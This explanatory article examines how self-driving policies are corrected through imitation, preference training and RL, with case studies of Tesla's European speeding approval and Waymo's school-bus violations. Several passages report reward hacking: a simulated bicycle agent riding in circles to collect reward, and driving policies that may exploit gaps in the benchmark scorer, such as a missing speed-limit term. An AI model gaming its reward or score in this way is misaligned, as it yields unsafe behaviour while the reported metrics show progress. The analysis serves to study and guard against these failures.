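Before any correction, this rule alone raised the Driving Score from 56.28 to 61.82, a larger gain than one round of both training stages added later. The car finished more routes, and the share that timed out halved from 28.76 to 14.29 percent. But the infraction factor fell from 0.77 to 0.67, which means more or worse infractions, and the success rate barely changed.

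Liu and colleagues explain that their model detects traffic lights as objects but doesn't explicitly recognise whether they are red or green. If so, neither good nor bad examples could reliably teach it when to go. The way they collected takeovers probably contributed to the problem, because a car that stands still for too long is unlikely to risk a collision or produce a large difference in steering, so the expert had little reason to take over. In TakeVLA, which reduced the problem, the expert also intervened when the car got stuck.

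A penalty can make this habit worse, because a stationary car rarely hits anything. *Lao Siji* (2026), another adaptation of openpilot, uses a training method designed to prevent this. In simulation, the original model's plans gradually slowed towards a stop. In some situations, the new training supplies a corrected path. If the car falls behind with nothing to yield to, this path brings it back to the speed of the human driver or the surrounding traffic. In others, the training only penalises the plan. These penalties can bend the planned path away from an obstacle but can't shorten it, so the policy can't avoid them by slowing down.

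### Other comparisons from the same starting model

The results of *VL-DPO* (Xu, Jerfel and colleagues, 2026), a study with co-authors at Waymo, suggest the opposite of TakeAD's. The study started from a model that predicts paths from a map and the movements of road users. Human raters had scored three possible paths for each scene from 0 to 10, and one version of the model learned to imitate the highest-rated path. Another version trained with DPO on pairs chosen by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general AI model, which picked the best of 12 paths that the driving model had generated. The rating in the table reflects how well the model's paths matched the ones people preferred.

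| Training | Rating | Distance from the preferred path |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 7.29 | 3.11 m |
| Preference pairs from Gemini only | 7.44 | 3.79 m |
| Imitation only | 7.84 | 3.08 m |
| Imitation and human preference pairs | 8.01 | 2.67 m |
| Imitation and preference pairs from Gemini | 8.16 | 2.88 m |

Imitation alone worked clearly better than preference training alone, but the imitation examples came from people and the preference pairs came from Gemini. Gemini could also choose only among paths the model had already generated, and its choices rated just 0.07 points higher than the model's own most likely path. The fourth row is more informative because the good examples and the preference pairs both came from the human ratings. There, adding comparisons with worse paths raised the rating by 0.17 points. All these figures are from recorded scenes, so they don't measure how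 the model would drive.

*AutoDrive-R²* (2025) also compares supervised training with RL, starting both from the same general vision-language model. Supervised training reduced the model's average distance from the human path from 1.45 to 0.27 metres, while RL alone reduced it to 0.33 metres. This measure favours imitation and can't capture RL's usual advantage in closed-loop driving.

Experiments with language models are cleaner. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), researchers used RL to train models on only their correct answers or only their wrong ones. When a model was already good at the subject, either approach gave most of the improvement that came from training on all the answers. When it wasn't, training on correct answers was more reliable.

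An invented example shows why a policy's existing skill might matter. Suppose a policy has a 60 percent chance of hitting a parked van, 30 percent of mounting the pavement and 10 percent of passing safely. If training rules out hitting the van and the other probabilities keep their proportions, the car mounts the pavement 75 percent of the time. If the policy had started with 10 percent for the pavement and 30 percent for passing safely, the same training would make it pass safely 75 percent of the time. This is consistent with what Liu and colleagues suspect about preference training without imitation.

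Other experiments with language models found that rewarding correct answers and penalising wrong ones also affect variety differently. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that penalising wrong answers alone improved accuracy while preserving the range of answers. In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), training on correct answers alone quickly narrowed that range, and training on only correct or only wrong answers harmed the models' reasoning. A driving policy may need some of this variety to get out of an unfamiliar situation. However, the correct answers in these experiments came from the models themselves rather than from someone else's demonstrations.

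No driving study appears to have run an equally well-controlled test. Such a test would take one trained policy and train three versions of it further, using the same takeovers and the same amount of training. The first would imitate the expert's actions, the second would only make the overruled actions less likely, and the third would do both.

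## Who decides what is bad, and do the corrections last?

Before developers can delete a recording, reject a path or deduct points, they have to decide that the driving was bad. This is easy for a collision but harder for speeding, because the law, the habits of other drivers and an automatic score can lead to three different verdicts on the same car.

### Three verdicts on one speed

A car driving at 44 km/h in a 30 km/h street is legally speeding, but if the traffic around it is moving at 45 km/h, it is driving as people normally do. A policy trained by imitation will tend to drive the same way.

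Many research teams would use an automatic score to decide what is bad, but none of the EPDMS components that Zhang and colleagues list covers the speed limit. A car that speeds without getting close to anyone therefore loses no points, and the progress term can only help it. Some other scores, such as nuPlan's, do cover the speed limit.

EPDMS also relies on human practice. On navhard, the set of difficult scenes, it waives a penalty if the human driver in the recording committed the same failure. This makes sense where the map puts the edge of the road in the wrong place, but it also means that a policy can make the same real mistake as the driver without being penalised.

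Tesla asked European regulators to accept the speed of other traffic as a standard. One of the five exemptions in its dossier would let the system raise its maximum speed above the detected limit to suit the vehicles around it. One of Tesla's reasons is that the software may get a limit wrong, which could make the car drive much more slowly than everyone else.

To support the request, Tesla drew 708 random samples from its European engineering fleet. In all of them, the system had raised its maximum speed and the car was above the detected limit. Tesla dropped the samples below 25 km/h, which left 680. In 668 of these (98 percent), the car was at or below the median speed of nearby vehicles going the same way. In the other 12, it was slightly above the median but no faster than the fastest vehicle.

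This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Every sample had to include at least one other vehicle ahead or behind, so the study leaves out speeding on an empty road. If there was only one other vehicle, its speed was the median. A car that follows another in the same lane also can't drive faster than the car in front for long, whatever its policy. The study compares the car's speed with that of other traffic, not with the posted limit. It doesn't show how often the detected limit was wrong, so a reader can't separate corrected misreadings from ordinary speeding.

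### The regulators' response

RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved the system in April 2026, and several other countries then recognised its decision. The approved system could exceed the speed limit in two ways. It could adapt its speed to the surrounding traffic, which Traficom, the Finnish transport agency, describes as a departure from current legislation. The driver could also set a speed offset of up to 50 percent above the limit.

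Both functions drew objections. In June, a Swedish transport authority recommended voting against EU-wide approval unless Tesla disabled the ability to speed, according to Claims Journal's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* (2026). In *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety organisation, called on the EU to reject both functions.

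Germany negotiated a compromise. Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026) reports that the German transport minister announced a 10 percent cap on 6 October and that RDW approved it on 3 November. The margin now resets to zero whenever the driver starts the car, and other speed-related functions are off by default. RDW did not specify which ones, so it is unclear whether they include the function that matches the speed of other traffic.

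RDW also checked the system's behaviour after the change and found no adverse effect. It called the changes minor and said the system works as before, so Tesla probably limited a setting without retraining the policy. Limiting a setting is simpler than collecting better demonstrations or adding negative feedback when the developer can write the desired limit as a number.

However, the cap only works if the system has the correct speed limit. Johanna.be, a Belgian group that campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists, tested the system over about 400 km in July. *Tesla’s supervised self-driving system often misreads speed limits, Belgian safety group finds* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the car exceeded the limit on most of the 30 km/h stretches around Brussels, averaging 44 km/h. The screen showed that the car had recognised the 30 km/h signs, but it often displayed a limit of 50 km/h.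 A 10 percent margin allows 33 km/h in a 30 km/h zone, but 55 km/h if the system uses a limit of 50. The group also found the car cautious around pedestrians and cyclists, so a general rating of its caution could have missed the fault.

The 10 percent cap matches neither the law nor ordinary practice, and countries have disagreed about it. Lautier's *Tesla : fini le pilote automatique à 150 km/h* reports that Sweden wants no speeding at all. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reports that France had objected to speeding in towns but by 4 December planned to vote for approval. Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* (2026) reports that the European Commission requires further changes first.

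The member states could vote on 15 December 2026, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing 65 percent of the population. The Danish road authority, cited in TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish*, says that if the EU rejects the system, the Dutch approval will lapse after six months and the national approvals based on it will end too.

### One score for training and testing

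Researchers can avoid such negotiations by training directly on a benchmark's score. Yang and colleagues describe this as a common form of reward and give PDMS and EPDMS as examples. Teams also report these two scores as their main results on NAVSIM. A learned reward isn't necessarily independent of these scores. IRL-VLA, one of the methods in the survey, trains its reward model on labels derived from EPDMS.

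A simple model shows how this exaggerates progress. Suppose a path's score is its real quality plus an independent error, each with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest-scoring of 100 random paths will score about 3.5 points above average. On average, half of that advantage is error, so the path is only about 1.8 points better than average. Grading it again with the same scorer would still put it 3.5 points above average.

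New test scenes help if the scorer's errors are random, because a policy can't benefit from the same lucky error everywhere. But if the scorer has a consistent gap, such as a missing speed limit, the policy could speed more and more while its score rises in both training and testing.

A different score can reveal the problem. NegWAM, which used EPDMS to select its negatives, improved only in the easy scenarios when its developers tested it in another simulator. The results that Yang and colleagues collected allow a wider comparison. Three of the policies have scores on both the first version of NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, where the policy drives for itself:

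| Policy | NAVSIM v1 (PDMS) | Bench2Drive (Driving Score) |
|---|---|---|
| EvaDrive | 94.9 | 64.96 |
| DriveDPO | 90.0 | 62.02 |
| AutoVLA | 89.1 | 78.84 |

The policy with the lowest PDMS drove best in closed loop, by a wide margin. Of the eleven policies with scores on both versions of NAVSIM, the three with the highest scores on the first version (EvaDrive, FLARE and CoPhy) have the three lowest on the second.

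These comparisons don't prove that any policy exploited a score. The teams used different networks and training data, and most of the eleven are so close together that chance could change their order. Yang and colleagues also find that NAVSIM results in general now cluster so tightly that a small lead is hard to interpret. They recommend using harder scenes and reporting the components separately.

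Scorers can also contain mistakes. The current NAVSIM v2 protocol corrects an inconsistency in how the benchmark waived penalties for failures that the human driver also made. If a team had trained a policy on the faulty score, testing it with the same score could not have exposed the error.

### Rewards that policies exploit

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, so a policy can exploit a score without understanding it. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for moving towards the goal but did not penalise it for moving away. The program learned to ride in circles near the start, because it earned a reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal.

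The remedy in that case is to make the penalty for each metre of retreat equal to the reward for each metre of approach. If the distance to the goal is d₀ at the start and d_T at the end, the rewards then add up to d₀ − d_T whatever the route, so driving in a full circle gives a total of zero.

With cars, the known cases are less extreme. The rules-only version of DriveDPO scored higher than the version that copied human paths, but it drove more dangerously. People can also exploit a score. The Tübingen team improved its result on the CARLA leaderboard by programming its car to stop early.

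Yang and colleagues warn that a combined score may rise because the policy improved an easy component, while safety got worse. PDMS illustrates this. Suppose a policy's progress rises from 80 to 95 percent, but it comes dangerously close to another vehicle in an extra 5 percent of scenes. If nothing else changes and it never crashes or leaves the road, its score changes by

100 × (5 × 0.15 − 5 × 0.05) / 12 ≈ +4.2 points

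On a benchmark where teams compete over tenths of a point, this would look like a major advance.

### Side effects of correction

Penalties for dangerous driving can make a policy too hesitant. A possible example is Tesla's version 12.1, an early release of its end-to-end software. After more than 500 miles, a tester found that the car spent too much time at stop signs, according to autoevolution's *Tesla FSD Beta Tester Shares His Honest Opinion About V12.1*. One person's impression can't establish the cause. Tesla may have overcorrected the rolling stop, the car may have had the inertia problem, or it may have been slow to recognise that the road was clear.

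Filtering could cause long waits too. In the earlier example with invented numbers, 4,500 of the 5,000 full stops were for cross traffic. If those drivers waited four seconds on average and the other 500 waited one, the average wait in the filtered data would be 3.7 seconds. A policy that didn't learn why the drivers had waited might wait about that long at an empty intersection.

Training on corrections can also damage skills that the policy already had, as probably happened when TakeVLA trained on takeover data alone. According to Yang and colleagues, many developers use a teacher or reference model to keep the policy from drifting too far. A frozen reference also protects the old faults. CRAFT, another method in their survey, uses a running average of the policy's own weights:

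θ_avg ← m θ_avg + (1 − m) θ

With m = 0.999, for example, the average mainly reflects the last few thousand training steps. The averaging prevents sudden changes, but over a long training run the policy can still move far from where it started, which may make it better or worse. PaIR-Drive instead trains a separate imitation branch alongside the reinforcement learning.

Zhang and colleagues kept the imitation loss when they trained NegWAM, and ordinary driving did not get worse on their benchmark. They continued training for up to 30,000 steps, three times as long as for the main result. NegWAM stayed ahead of a version that received only further imitation training, so the correction lasted through more training of the same kind. A production model would later also train on new recordings, which might bring the old fault back.

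Another possible side effect of preference training is that the preferred answer becomes less likely along with the rejected one. In 2024, Noam Razin and colleagues found this in language models trained with DPO and called it likelihood displacement. It can happen because DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' likelihoods. In one experiment, training a model to refuse harmful requests lowered its refusal rate from 74.4 to 33.4 percent. The effect was strongest when the model represented the two answers in similar ways, because making one less likely then also made the other less likely.

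In driving, near misses could produce such pairs. The network may barely distinguish a path that just clears the kerb from one that clips it. The most useful comparisons for teaching safety might therefore also be the most likely to cause displacement.

The evidence from driving is only indirect. In the VL-DPO study, preference training alone moved the model's paths further from the ones people preferred, although its rating rose slightly. Either displacement or a difference between Gemini's choices and those of the human raters could explain this. Developers can guard against displacement by adding a loss that directly raises the preferred path's probability, as the CSN method does. They can also record that probability before and after training, which takes almost no extra effort.

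### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose a policy commits a fault with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below p, this chance must be no more than 5 percent, which gives

n ≥ ln 20 / p ≈ 3/p

Few trials are needed to check that a common fault has been corrected. If a policy used to roll through most stop signs, a handful of full stops in a row is good evidence of a change. Showing that a fault occurs less than once in 1,000 trials takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and showing that it occurs less than once in 10,000 takes about 30,000. In general, showing that the failure rate is below p takes about 3/p trials if there are no failures and about 4.7/p if there is one.

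Even a good repair can fail such a test. If it reduces the failure rate to a tenth of p, the policy still has about a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 3/p trials.

On Tesla's fixed test routes in six European cities, the car gave way to trams in all 1,181 tests, but by the 3/p rule its failure rate could still be as high as one in 390. At stop signs, the safety driver intervened in 191 of 2,707 tests, or 7.1 percent, the second-highest rate among 24 types of test. A new version would need about 42 stop-sign tests without an intervention to show that its rate is below 7.1 percent, and 300 to show that it is below 1 percent.

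These numbers are valid only if the trials were independent, and Tesla's were not. The cars drove the six routes 611 times and encountered an average of 4.4 stop signs per drive, so the 2,707 tests probably involved only a few dozen signs. Passing the test 100 times at the same sign is much weaker evidence than passing it at 100 different signs.

Tesla's margins of error are also too narrow for small samples. For a test the car passed four times out of four, Tesla's table gives 51.01 percent as the lower limit of the pass rate. The exact method Tesla names gives 39.8 percent, and the printed figure matches a less cautious approximation. The difference is negligible with thousands of tests.

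The same calculation applies to distance. Tesla reports no collisions caused by the system in 993,940 test miles in Europe, which rules out a rate above about one per 330,000 miles. The safety drivers may have prevented some collisions, so this result is for the car and driver together. According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, customers had driven nearly 40,000 Teslas a total of about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands without any relevant incidents. This would put the rate below one per 8 million kilometres, but RDW doesn't define "relevant incident" in that document, and ordinary speeding presumably doesn't count.

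A corrected fault can also return after retraining because of new data or just a different random seed, so developers have to repeat the tests for every new version of the policy. RDW has increased Tesla's reporting from once a year to once a month. Yang and colleagues note that most research uses failures only once, as a fixed dataset for one round of training. They propose a continuing cycle in which developers collect failures, train on them and test the new policy on the same kinds of difficult cases.

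### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's robotaxis show how hard it is to confirm a repair on public roads. Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026) reports that Waymo combines end-to-end learning with written rules and maps. The case is therefore not a test of imitation learning, and the public record doesn't show which part of the software was at fault.

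In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation the following month. The Austin school district counted 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars between the start of the school year in August and 20 November. At least five happened after Waymo had told the district about a software update.

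In December, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles, all of which it said had received corrected software by 17 November. It also worked with the district in December to record school buses with their lights and stop arms operating. But the violations continued, and there had been more than 20 in Austin by the time the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opened its own investigation in January 2026.

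In one of the January cases, according to the NTSB, the car stopped and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the school bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus. Training on more recordings of school buses might have let the car proceed correctly without help, but it could not have corrected the assistant's mistake.

Nineteen violations in about 13 weeks is roughly 1.5 a week. At that rate, the chance of two weeks without a violation is only about 5 percent, so two school weeks without one would have been good evidence of some improvement. Showing that the rate had fallen below one violation per school year would have taken about three school years without a violation, with the same number of cars. The district could count the violations because its buses carry cameras that record passing cars. Few other driving faults are recorded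 as reliably by an independent party.

### Tesla's red lights

NHTSA's investigation into Teslas that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road has to rely on weaker records, such as complaints. The agency opened the case as a preliminary evaluation, which it can close or follow with an engineering analysis and a recall request. It later gave Tesla until 23 February 2026 to answer its questions.

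When the investigation began, NHTSA noted that Tesla had already acted on the problem at the Joppa intersection where several of the incidents had happened. Tesla may have corrected the map there or trained the policy on more examples from there. Either repair might work in Joppa but leave the same fault at a similar intersection elsewhere.

Tesla's fleet drives more than enough miles to test a repair. If a car ran a red light once in 10 million miles, it would take 30 million miles without a violation to show that the rate had fallen. Tesla's customers drove nearly 2 billion miles with the system in 2025, or about 5.5 million a day, so the fleet would cover that distance in less than a week. But somebody has to notice the violations. If the car runs a red light without hitting anyone, the driver may not report it, and takeover logs omit any violation the driver didn't stop. To count violations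 properly, Tesla would have to check the recorded drives, including the uneventful ones.
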